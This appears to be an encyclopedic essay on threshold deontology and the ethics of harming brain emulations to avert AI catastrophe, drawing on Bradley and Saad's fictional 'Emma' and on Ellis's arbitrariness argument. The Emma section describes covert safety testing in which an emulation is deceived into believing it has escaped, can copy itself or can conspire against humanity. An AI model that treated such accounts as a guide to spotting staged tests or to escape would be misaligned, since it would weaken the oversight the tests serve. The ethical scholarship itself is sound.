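# Threshold deontology and harm to emulated human minds in the name of averting catastrophe

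## Emulated minds, rights and thresholds

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that killing or torturing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good than harm, but that this prohibition gives way when keeping it would allow a great enough disaster. Philosophers usually discuss the view using cases about hidden bombs and runaway trolleys. A more recent application concerns human minds that run as software. Some researchers hope such minds could lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), but building and testing them might harm them. Anyone who defended that harm would probably argue as a threshold deontologist would, calling it a grave wrong to a few that spares a very large number of others.

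### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. People also call an emulation of a human brain an uploaded mind. Specialists distinguish emulation from simulation, a contrast that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

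This difference is much of what makes emulations morally interesting. If the software contains the same internal causes as the person, whatever makes it wrong to torture the person is plausibly present in the software too. Few people would say that of the diary model. Nobody has shown that an emulation would be conscious, and Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave the question aside. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, set a lower bar, under which a system merits moral consideration if, given our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. It is hard to see how a faithful copy of a human brain could fail to meet it.

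To build an emulation, researchers would have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the brain's wiring by slicing and imaging it after death, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. So far they have done this only in part, and mostly for very small animals. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half. Wiring maps are more complete. The largest to date covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), whose team helped to make that map, write in *A connectomics milestone* that modelling the 86 billion neurons of the human brain remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre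 of cortex, about a millionth of the whole, and by the time of the 2025 report people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Announcements sometimes overstate what has been achieved. In March 2026 Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported that a model built from a fly's wiring map was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later his company, Eon Systems, published a fuller and much more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model steers the body through a handful of neurons, separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, and learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger are largely missing. Work at human scale has had similar limits. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors,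 at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than a cell is wide.

That description comes from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Schons, who led the 2025 report. By his rough estimates, a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and a human one will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions, though the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals' data and without any particular person's memories. An emulation of a specific person, which raises the moral question most sharply, would come later.

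### Why some people want emulations for AI safety

The usual worry about advanced AI is that its developers will fail to give it goals that fit human values. A human emulation might avoid this problem because it would get its values from a human being. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes this argument to Bostrom (2014) and adds that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives to count as an improvement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a proposal to emulate especially moral people. Organisers of the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked whether researchers could speed up emulation enough for trustworthy software minds to exist before untrustworthy ones become dangerous. The most ambitious version would start with a faithful emulation and make it more intelligent step by step, in the hope that the resulting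 superintelligence stays humane because it began as a human.

Each of these arguments has met objections. People are also aggressive and hungry for power, and a copy might behave worse than its original because its environment and abilities would be very different. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers would have to produce partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give ordinary AI developers dangerous capabilities. The fullest sceptical assessment is a 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Its author expects human-level AI well before human emulation, and estimates that one emulation running at natural speed would occupy around 20,000 high-end AI chips, costing some $40,000 an hour. The author is also sceptical of enhancement, because small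 biochemical changes already alter a person's character, and making someone much cleverer is a far larger change with effects that would be hard to check. The strategy would also need the rest of the world to pause building ordinary AI in the meantime. The author estimates a chance of about 1 percent that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to such a pause.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about timing, and Schons himself, who came to the field hoping to reduce the risks of AI, is now less certain that emulation would help. But even a weak case matters when humanity's survival is at stake, so someone will propose research on emulations if it lowers the chance of catastrophe even a little. Bradley and Saad argue that some of that research could wrong the emulations themselves by wrongfully destroying them, deceiving them or making them suffer.

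### Constraints and the surgeon

Whether such a benefit could justify such a wrong depends on what makes acts right or wrong. Consequentialism is the view that this depends only on how good or bad their outcomes are. The standard case against it concerns a surgeon with five patients who are dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If the choice has no other important effects, such as a scandal or a public afraid to go to hospitals, five lives outweigh one. A consequentialist then has to conclude that the surgeon not only may but should kill the healthy patient, which almost everyone finds appalling.

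Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Deontologists explain the surgeon case by a constraint, which prohibits treating someone in a certain way even when that would do more good. The victim has a corresponding right not to be treated that way. A constraint differs from a goal. Someone whose goal was to minimize murders would commit one to prevent two, but a deontologist who accepts a constraint against murder would refuse.

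On one influential account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses the patient's body, without consent, as the means of saving the others. By contrast, most people think a bystander may switch a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it will kill one. The bystander doesn't need the one worker, since the five would survive just as well if the second track were empty. An emulation in a harmful experiment is in the patient's position. The researchers need it, because what they hope to learn comes from what they do to it. On this account, the constraint applies at full strength, provided that the emulation can have rights at all.

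Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the old motto that justice should be done even if the world perishes. But suppose that a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures one innocent person. Many philosophers think a moral theory is refuted if it forbids the torture even then. An absolutist can accept the conclusion and call the result tragic. The main alternative is to keep the constraint but set a limit on it.

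### The threshold

Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the view that a moral constraint holds until the harm averted by breaking it reaches a threshold. Below that threshold, breaking the constraint is wrong however much better the outcome would be. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but one may do it to save a thousand. In *Deontology*, Rawling writes that absolutists give the reason not to kill an innocent person infinite strength, while threshold deontologists give it finite strength, though more than the value of the victim's life alone would account for.

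The view still differs from consequentialism in many cases. If *T* is a thousand lives, a threshold deontologist and a consequentialist disagree whenever killing one person would save at least two but fewer than a thousand, as with the surgeon's five patients. They may also disagree about what counts towards *H*. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the threshold as easier to reach by averting something horrible than by making comfortable people very well off. A laboratory that harmed emulations to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have a better defence than one that harmed them to cure baldness or double everyone's income.

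Threshold deontologists disagree about whether *T* is the same for every wrong. If the threshold is fixed, constraints give way at the same level of averted harm whatever the wrong, while a sliding threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least a thousand lives. A wrong one tenth as grave would then require saving a hundred lives if the threshold slides in proportion, but still a thousand if it is fixed. The fixed requirement seems far too strict for something like a broken promise, so its defenders would do well to apply it only to the gravest prohibitions. Even then, it has the awkward implication that torturing a hundred people needs no stronger justification than torturing one. How much harm a research programme with many victims must avert to be permissible depends on which version is correct, and on whether separate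 wrongs to separate victims add up to one larger wrong.

Another division concerns whether violating the constraint above the threshold is merely permitted or also required. Alexander writes that one is then "permitted, and perhaps required" to do what the constraint had forbidden, and Rawling hedges in much the same way. If violation is merely permitted, a laboratory that declines to harm its emulations does nothing wrong, even with a catastrophe in prospect, but if it is required, the laboratory is at fault. The Stanford entry describes consequentialism as taking over at the threshold, which points towards a requirement, since under consequentialism acts are optional only when outcomes tie for best. A deontologist who prefers permission can reply that only the prohibition has lapsed, and that people keep their ordinary freedom not to do everything that would make the world better. But the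 entry calls it equally plausible that this freedom also runs out when enough is at stake.

The idea predates its name. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended rights as constraints on what anyone may do in pursuit of good ends, but left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore answered that question in his 1989 article "Torture and the Balance of Evils", declaring himself a threshold deontologist. Larry Alexander became one of the view's most persistent critics, and he and Moore later wrote the Stanford entry together.

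How much harm to an emulation threshold deontology would permit depends on three questions. The first is where the threshold lies, since any particular number looks arbitrary compared with one slightly higher or lower. The second is whether a small chance of averting a catastrophe can be enough to meet the threshold. In the hidden bomb case, a million people will certainly die unless someone acts, whereas an experiment on an emulation might lower the probability of a catastrophe by a tiny amount. It is unclear whether slightly reducing a risk to billions counts in the same way as rescuing thousands. The third is whether threshold deontology remains distinct from consequentialism once its defenders have said where the threshold is and how it moves, or whether it amounts to consequentialism with extra weight on the harms that agents themselves cause.

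## Emma: an emulation harmed in the name of safety

The most detailed account of how safety work could harm an emulation is a piece of fiction by Bradley and Saad, set in 2080. About forty years earlier, a series of AI disasters led governments to ban systems more advanced than the leading one of 2030. The ban does not cover emulations, and a non-profit company called OpenMind hopes to use them to end wage labour and greatly extend human life. A few critics warn that emulations with the wrong goals would endanger humanity, and safety rules require the company to test what it builds, including its first human emulation, Emma.

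Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to combine in one life the wrongs that developers could easily commit while trying to align an emulation (make its goals fit human values). They don't offer the story as a forecast. They allow that most real emulations might be destroyed too early to go through everything Emma does.

### How OpenMind makes Emma safe

In the story, OpenMind builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and sets many of her parameters to averages across their brains, so she is not a copy of any one person. The result is barely a mind at first, and engineers improve it by trial and error. After several million subjective years (the time a biological brain would need for the same amount of processing), Emma's thinking resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she plausibly has sensations and emotions, though in a disjointed stream. She thinks coherently only after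 another million or so.

At that point her intelligence triggers the safety rules. OpenMind secretly places her in virtual situations that set her values against humanity's interests, and often tricks her into believing she has escaped and can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also erase her memory when she behaves well, so she never has time to form a plan. An automated process attaches stress, anxiety or fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. OpenMind then subjects her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that misfortune doesn't change her goals. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

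Customers may now use Emma under supervision. Meanwhile, OpenMind runs many copies of her together in sealed virtual worlds and gives them apparent chances to conspire against humanity. After about 10 billion subjective years of this testing, the company puts her on general release, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes. At 80 years per lifetime, this last round of testing alone lasts about 125 million human lifetimes.

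OpenMind does some of this for productivity rather than safety. Emma works badly after about a hundred subjective years without a reset and does nothing useful while asleep, so OpenMind keeps rolling her back to earlier, more productive states. For much office work, she does best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. The need to avert a catastrophe can't justify rolling her back for these reasons, because doing so doesn't help avert one.

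### Ten wrongs and the rights behind them

Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. They take no position on whether a more basic wrong explains them all. But a threshold deontologist needs to know which constraint each wrong would break, so the table sorts them by the right at stake.

| Right | Alleged wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be killed | Destruction | Deletes whole copies of Emma, leaving nothing of the person |
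| Not to be made to suffer | Infliction of suffering | Trains her with painful stimuli, tests her with bereavement and exclusion, and exposes her to cruel users |
| Control of one's own mind | Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals that conflict with the company's |
| | Deception | Misleads her about where she is and whether her choices are real |
| | Stunting | Caps or removes her abilities for reasons that do not benefit her |
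| Privacy | Surveillance | Monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge |
| Liberty | Confinement | Keeps her in secure environments and blocks her attempts to leave |
| Fair terms of work | Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her or obtaining her free consent |
| Political participation | Disenfranchisement | Denies her a vote, property, contracts and political views of her own |
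| None that is obvious | Creation | Brings her into existence for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm |

Creation fits the scheme badly because nobody exists beforehand to hold a right against being created. Bradley and Saad reply that good parents mean to love a child for its own sake, whereas OpenMind makes Emma as an instrument and can foresee harms far greater than those of an ordinary life. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, worries that an emulation may have an adult's mind yet depend on other people as completely as a small child does, perhaps for its whole existence, and that it cannot agree to this in advance. But he thinks creating such a being would be permissible if everyone could be relied on to treat it justly. That seems right, and it suggests that creating Emma is wrong mainly because of what OpenMind intends to do to her afterwards.

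Bradley and Saad reject a more familiar excuse for destroying Emma, that OpenMind may delete her in self-defence because she might endanger humanity. They point out that OpenMind deletes many copies while they are still too confused to threaten anyone. Even the coherent Emma poses no immediate threat, and killing her resembles assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities. If she is more dangerous than any scientist, that is because OpenMind created her knowing the risk, so it can hardly plead self-defence.

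The ten wrongs differ in gravity. If the threshold slides, a modest benefit could justify the surveillance or the denial of a vote, and the hard cases are killing, severe suffering and perhaps brainwashing on the scale that Emma undergoes. The list may also be incomplete. Bradley and Saad add what they call a meta-challenge, to show that Emma suffers no other serious wrong, including "alien harms" that human beings cannot undergo or even imagine. This challenge is especially awkward for defenders of a sliding threshold, because they cannot say how much good would justify a harm whose gravity nobody can estimate.

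OpenMind might deny that it wrongs Emma. It could argue that her life is good for her on balance, especially if the engineers add a great deal of pleasure, and that it would realistically never have created her otherwise. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company under market pressure would pay to make her life good, given that most people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives. Compensation also doesn't generally cancel a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. And giving pleasure to a later copy does not benefit the earlier copies that OpenMind has already deleted.

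Consent would be a better answer if OpenMind could obtain it, because on most views a person who freely agrees to a harmful experiment waives at least part of their right against it. But Emma cannot consent to the process that first makes her able to consent, and any later consent would be uninformed, because the tests work only if she is deceived. Bradley and Saad also think stronger evidence of consent is needed when a procedure harms the person and mainly benefits others, as when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

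### The lesser evil

A more promising defence concedes that OpenMind harms Emma but holds that the alternative would be a greater evil. Bradley and Saad consider three versions of it. The first is that if OpenMind slowed down to treat Emma well, less ethical companies would overtake it, and emulations would fare far worse. The second is that treating her ethically would unduly raise the risk that unsafe emulations disempower humanity. The third is that emulation would benefit civilization so much that postponing those benefits would be worse than mistreating Emma. Since OpenMind hopes to extend human life, it could count deaths among the harms of delay.

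Their general reply is that history is full of atrocities in which people harmed outsiders to promote their own group's interests. In other areas of life, they add, we rightly set an extremely high bar for harming some individuals for the possible benefit of others. We should therefore be sceptical of OpenMind by default.

They also reply that the appeal to rivals tends to be self-fulfilling. If every company reasons this way, each helps create the race it cites as its excuse, whereas if every company refused to mistreat its emulations, the pressure would ease. They grant that this reply may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races is difficult, but they think the front runner has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous one. They offer no separate reply about disempowerment or delay. They claim that OpenMind owes a justification and that one is harder to find than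 it might seem, but they do not conclude that aligning such minds is unjustifiable in principle.

A threshold deontologist can defend OpenMind here, because a large enough benefit could clear even an extremely high bar. Many people have falsely claimed that a catastrophe left them no choice, so the argument from history gives good reason to distrust such claims and to demand strong evidence of the danger. But it doesn't show that no danger could be great enough. A threshold deontologist could accept all ten of Bradley and Saad's charges and still hold that OpenMind may go ahead if humanity's survival really depends on it.

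Of the three versions, disempowerment gains most from this, because the permanent subjection or death of everyone alive would exceed almost any threshold that philosophers have proposed. Delay gains least, at least if the lost benefit is greater comfort, which counts for less towards the threshold on Alexander's account. In the version about rivals, a company mistreats some emulations so that its rivals mistreat fewer. Below the threshold, a deontologist rejects this because it treats the constraint against mistreatment as a goal. Above it, the argument depends on how much worse the rivals would be, which OpenMind has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

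But threshold deontology also supplies a stronger objection than general scepticism. In the case of the hidden bomb, torture is the only way to stop a disaster that is already coming. OpenMind could prevent the disaster it fears by not building emulations. A company that builds a bomb and then tortures someone to make it safe has not shown that the constraint against torture was overridden, because it could have respected the constraint and avoided the explosion by not building the bomb. OpenMind could reply that if it holds back, somebody else will build dangerous emulations anyway. That may be true, but then the defence from disempowerment rests on the appeal to rivals, the version that Bradley and Saad have done most to weaken.

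The scale of the testing also matters. Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves at least a thousand lives, that this requirement rises in proportion to the wrong, and that wrongs to separate victims add up. If the last 10 billion years of tests were as grave as killing 125 million people, OpenMind would have to save 125 billion lives, more than fifteen times the number of people now living. Much of that time may be uneventful, so the comparison probably overstates the wrong. But even if the wrong were a tenth as grave, OpenMind would have to save 12.5 billion lives, which is still more than the whole present population. If the threshold were instead fixed at a thousand lives, saving that population would justify the tests by a huge margin.

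### Damaged emulations and trial and error

Emma eventually becomes coherent, but many emulations might not. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explained that early scans may be flawed and could produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. A suffering human emulation, he said, is as bad as a suffering human. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), in a passage that appears in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in a given condition, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might then accumulate large numbers of emulation "patients" who consume resources, contribute nothing further to the research and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

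Emotional distress raises a harder question, because a duty to keep an emulation running may require prolonging its misery. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights "yet have existences not worth experiencing or be unable to express [their] wishes". He asked whether one should then end the emulation or store it indefinitely, but did not answer. Storage has no close equivalent in human medicine. An emulation that is saved and switched off feels nothing, and someone could restart it if a remedy were found. So a laboratory that deletes its damaged emulations needs to explain why it could not have stored them.

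Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, shows why laboratories might produce many damaged emulations. He was describing the pressures of economic competition, not recommending that anyone give in to them. An employer could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of education, keep the best performers as a template for the next generation and delete the rest. Engineers could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. He says the method depends on being able to delete the failures, because the experimenters need the computing power for new attempts. But they could free that power without erasing the failed copies, since a stored copy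 uses none.

He adds that competition may force firms to adopt alterations that raise the risk of insanity or changed values, where a small gain in productivity lets one group of emulations outbid another for hardware. The same techniques have uses in safety. An experimenter could test copies of a saved emulation in staged situations until their loyalties were clear, then make any number of further copies with the same motives. Shulman suggests that careful selection, testing and cultivation of early emulations might be the best way to keep later ones humane. This is the kind of work that OpenMind does, and Shulman's account makes a research programme that harms emulations for the sake of safety easier to imagine than Emma's story alone would.

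Shulman suggests that such work might wrong nobody if the emulations were willing to be deleted. Some might be, as a soldier may be willing to die for a country, particularly if other copies survive to carry on their projects. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment, knowing that a backup will replace it. He notes that current research ethics would forbid this, but that ideas of acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. The emulations' willingness would remove much of the moral difficulty, provided nobody had engineered it.

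### The example programme

Emma's case is too complicated for calculation. She suffers ten kinds of wrong over billions of years, in an unstated number of copies, to avert a danger of unknown size that her makers created. The following invented example uses numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

A laboratory runs 1,000 trials to learn how a human mind's values change when engineers alter the mind. Each trial uses a separate copy of a human emulation. The alteration makes the copy suffer gravely for one subjective year, and then the researchers delete it. Together, the results lower by one in a million the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people on Earth.

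The usual way to measure such a benefit is in expected lives saved, the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in the probability that they are lost:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives.

If every trial contributes equally, each lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion and saves 8 expected lives. Whether tiny chances should count in this way is a separate question.

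The most important assumption is that each copy is conscious and counts as a person, with the same rights against torture and killing as any human being. Each copy is also assumed to be a different person from the original and from the other copies, so deleting one is killing a person even if the others keep running. The programme therefore tortures and kills 1,000 people.

Someone could accept that emulations have rights and still reject the second half of this assumption. Sandberg suggests that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which a backup replaces the deleted copy and only the memories since the last save are lost. Shulman mentions the view that this is no worse than waking after a night of drinking with no memory of it. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than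 a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. If people can survive in this way, the deletions in the example would matter much less, but no backup could undo the year of suffering, because the copy has already lived through it. The example uses the stricter view, that deletion kills, so that each trial breaks the constraints against both torture and killing.

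Some further stipulations simplify Emma's case. The copies have not consented, and nothing in their short lives compensates them. The laboratory did not create the threatening AI systems, which are other people's work. It has no harmless way to obtain the same results, and its estimate of the benefit is correct. Real researchers could rarely be sure of these last two points, so the programme is easier to defend than most actual proposals would be.

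The laboratory saves 8 expected lives for each person it tortures and kills, while the surgeon saves five for each person killed. A consequentialist who measures outcomes in expected lives would approve, unless the year of suffering is bad enough to outweigh the difference. An absolutist about torture or killing would forbid even the first trial. If the threshold is a thousand lives, a single trial falls far short, but the whole programme, if it counts as one act, saves eight times that number while torturing and killing a thousand people.

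## One murder to save 400 hostages: where the threshold lies

A threshold of a thousand lives is only an illustration, and it is hard to say what could make that or any other number correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. It ranks this first among the theoretical difficulties of threshold deontology.

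In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) developed the difficulty into an argument that threshold deontology cannot work. He claims that nothing could make one number right and its neighbours wrong, and that this kind of moral theory cannot tolerate such arbitrariness.

### Ellis's series

If terrorists will kill a hostage unless a bystander murders somebody else, most threshold deontologists would say that the bystander must refuse. Ellis assumes that a threshold deontologist will call the murder permissible, and perhaps required, if the terrorists will otherwise blow up a hijacked plane with 400 people on board. He then describes a series of cases between these two. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and the series continues up to Act 400. Somewhere along it, the murder changes from wrong to permissible.

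A threshold deontologist has to explain why murder is wrong in itself, how bad it would be for the hostages to die, and when their deaths would be bad enough to make the murder right. Ellis calls the last the sufficiency condition. Accounts of intrinsic wrongness and of the badness of death were easy to find, but he knew of no serious account of the sufficiency condition. Writers sympathetic to the view tended to say that somebody would have to supply one, without trying to do so themselves.

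He sets out the problem as four propositions, each of which a threshold deontologist seems bound to accept:

1. There is some number of lives at which the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way of specifying that number.
3. That number, if it exists, marks the difference between a morally wrong act and a morally right one.
4. The difference between moral right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

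These propositions cannot all be true. If the number exists, marks the difference between right and wrong, and can only be chosen arbitrarily, then that difference is arbitrary too, which the fourth proposition denies. Ellis considers the third proposition undeniable because it only describes what the number would do. A threshold deontologist must therefore show that the cutoff is not arbitrary, deny that there is a cutoff, allow that right and wrong can differ arbitrarily, or accept the contradiction.

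Ellis spends little time on the option of accepting the contradiction. Hostage cases of this kind have occurred, and a theory that contradicts itself about them cannot guide anyone's decision. One therefore could not defend the contradiction by citing Wittgenstein's remarks to the effect that contradictions do no harm until they have some practical effect.

### Good judgement and hidden cutoffs

Someone who puts the cutoff at ten deaths might say that the number is not arbitrary, because ten deaths are far worse than two. Ellis calls this defence silly. Ten deaths are also less bad than twenty, and neither comparison explains why ten are bad enough to justify a murder.

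A more respectable answer is that no formula settles such matters, but a wise person will use judgement to take everything relevant into account and reach a sensible decision. Ellis thinks this is little more than "bluff and rhetoric". He accepts that wise people may be unable to state their reasons, but he argues that there must be reasons, because judgement needs something to work on, and that saying the wise person weighs the murder against the deaths only restates the problem. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how, but she is responding to facts about the patient, and the next few hours will show whether she was right. But nothing would show that a person who drew the line at Act 40 had judged better than one who drew it at Act 60.

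Perhaps there is a correct cutoff that nobody knows. Ellis compares this idea with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at some exact but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false, but he can make sense of it, because there might be facts beyond human understanding about what a person is or when God provides a soul. He finds it much harder to make sense of a hidden reason for a cutoff at Act 27. Everyone already knows that one person dies and 27 live in that act, and it is difficult to imagine a further discovery that would show that murder becomes right at that point.

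Ellis admits that he cannot easily show that this position is incoherent, and it resembles a respectable view in the philosophy of language. Some philosophers hold that even the word "bald" has an exact boundary, a particular number of hairs, which nobody can discover. If they are right, "bad enough to justify murder" might have one too. An undiscoverable threshold would save the theory from contradiction, but it would not help anyone make a decision, and a laboratory could not use it to justify harming an emulation.

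### Two kinds of reason

Ellis traces the arbitrariness to the two kinds of reason a threshold deontologist has to weigh. For a deontologist, murder is intrinsically wrong, not wrong because it gets in the way of some goal. The case for saving the hostages rests entirely on the goal of making fewer bad things happen. Ellis thinks it plausible that reasons this different are incommensurable, meaning that there is no shared scale for comparing them.

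This might be true in either of two ways. It might make no sense to call either reason weightier, in which case the bystander faces two absolute demands and cannot resolve the conflict. Or it might be that no amount of good consequences could outweigh the prohibition on murder, which is absolutism. Threshold deontology is incompatible with both, because on that view preventing enough deaths does outweigh the prohibition.

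He contrasts this with a speed limit. A driver who breaks the limit on an empty road has a good excuse if he is taking a heart attack victim to hospital, but not if he is late for lunch. Nobody can say exactly where between these cases excuses become adequate. But the limit exists to protect life and limb, and the good excuses appeal to the same purpose, so people who disagree about a case know what they should be arguing about. If the wrongness of murder does not derive from any such purpose, people who disagree about Act 50 have nothing comparable to discuss.

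This diagnosis is the most important part of the argument and also the least secure. Two reasons may differ in kind and still be comparable. A promise to meet a friend for coffee is binding because it is a promise, whatever good the meeting would do, but almost everyone agrees that saving a stranger's life matters more. If the two kinds of reason had no common measure, this verdict would be as arbitrary as any other, and it does not seem to be. Ellis would answer that he granted the verdicts on Act 1 and Act 400 only for the sake of argument. But someone who is surer that it is right to break the promise than of any theory about incommensurable reasons can fairly conclude that at least a rough comparison is possible.

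Other moral theories face a similar difficulty, though that doesn't settle where the threshold lies. Consequentialists have to say how many migraines are as bad as a death, and Ellis doubts that the measurements they rely on are clearly coherent. In a footnote he also raises a problem for absolutists. Most of them allow killing in self-defence, but it is wrong to kill a man for standing on your gouty foot. Absolutists must therefore say how serious a threat has to be before killing the person who poses it ceases to be murder, and it is unclear what would make any answer correct.

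### Denying that there is a cutoff

A common response is that there is no exact point at which the murder changes from wrong to right. Ellis considers three versions of this response. In one, murder is always wrong, but in some circumstances a person simply has to do it. In another, murder is always wrong, but at some point letting the hostages die becomes more wrong. Neither version answers the original question, because saying when a person "has to" commit a murder, or when refusing becomes the greater wrong, is no easier than saying when the murder becomes right.

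Ellis thinks the third version is probably the most popular answer. It treats "wrong" like "bald". A man who gains one hair at a time will eventually stop being bald, though no single hair makes the difference, and there are clear cases at each end. Likewise, the murder could become gradually less wrong through the series until it was clearly right. This requires that wrongness come in degrees and that the series be a true continuum, and Ellis grants both. Murder seems more seriously wrong than theft, and there can always be a case between two others. For example, murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between Act 56 and Act 57.

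But a gradual change still has to happen somewhere. If it is arbitrary to say the murder becomes right at Act 57, it is no less arbitrary to say it becomes right roughly between Act 50 and Act 60, or between Act 7 and Act 20. The comparison with baldness, or with the passage from red to orange, fails here. People agree so deeply in their use of colour words that, although nobody can name the exact point where red ends, the approximate region is fixed, and nobody would put it in the middle of green. Ellis thinks agreement cannot fix even an approximate threshold for murder, because a person must be able to ask whether her whole society is wrong about a moral question, whereas it makes little sense to ask whether everyone is wrong about which things are called orange. If everybody settled on fifty lives and nobody could give a reason, he would find this an "utterly bizarre mystery" and learn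 nothing about morality from it.

Ellis is right that vagueness alone does not answer him. The reply that every interesting concept has blurred edges explains why there is no exact number, but not why the blur lies where it does. In any case, some of the best-known threshold deontologists did not have a gradual change in mind. Thomas Nagel wrote of a threshold at which the prohibition on murder gives way, and suggested the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example. Nozick said he had imagined the change as abrupt.

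### Accepting an arbitrary line

The remaining option is to accept that the line between right and wrong is arbitrary. Ellis argues that a threshold deontologist cannot do this, because the theory holds that the murder becomes right when, and because, the consequences of refusing are bad enough. If the threshold has to be chosen some other way, such as by convenience or a coin toss, the badness of the consequences is no longer what makes the murder right.

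Ellis thinks that a different theory, modelled on the law, could accept an arbitrary threshold. If hostage cases became common, a legislature might decide to write an exception into the law of murder, and it would need a number. The purpose of the law would indicate a rough range, and legislators could choose any point within it, since nothing would make one point better than another. Ellis suggests that moral requirements are a kind of residue of the law, with the same source and aims, but covering conduct that courts and police cannot practically regulate. He only sketches this theory, and it has an obvious drawback for deontologists, who wanted to say that murder is wrong in itself, because it makes the wrongness of murder depend on what the prohibition achieves.

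Still, the legal model shows what a non-arbitrary threshold might look like. Suppose a law on emergency killing aims only to save as many lives as possible, and of every fifty people who sincerely claim they must kill someone to prevent a disaster, only one is right. If the law let all fifty go ahead, fifty people would die to prevent one disaster, so the killings would save lives on balance only if that disaster would have killed more than fifty. A legislator could therefore justify requiring that at least fifty-one lives be at stake, and could revise the figure as evidence about false alarms came in. But this justification depends on people making mistakes, so if the claim is known to be true, as the example programme stipulates, the threshold would fall to just over one life for each life taken.

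### Moore on stringency

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) answers a related charge from Alexander, who suspects that deontologists added thresholds only to escape embarrassing counterexamples and that nothing else in their theory supports them. Moore starts with everyday cases, in which the duty not to kill defeats the case for saving a few more people. He argues that once we properly understand why the duty wins there, it is easier to understand why it loses when a disaster looms, since the most stringent obligation prevails in both situations.

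To illustrate the proposal with invented numbers, suppose the duty not to murder has a stringency of 100 and the duty to save people has a stringency of 1 for each life at stake. The duty not to murder then outweighs the duty to save in Act 5 and Act 99, but is outweighed in Act 101. The threshold is the point at which the duty to save becomes the stronger of the two, so it doesn't have to be added to the theory separately.

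This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are an afterthought, but a much weaker answer to Ellis, who would ask why the duty not to murder has a stringency of 100 and not 30 or 3,000. Moore recognizes that someone has to define stringency, for both kinds of obligation, in terms that do not presuppose what anyone ought to do. If the more stringent obligation were by definition the one that prevails, his principle would be true but uninformative.

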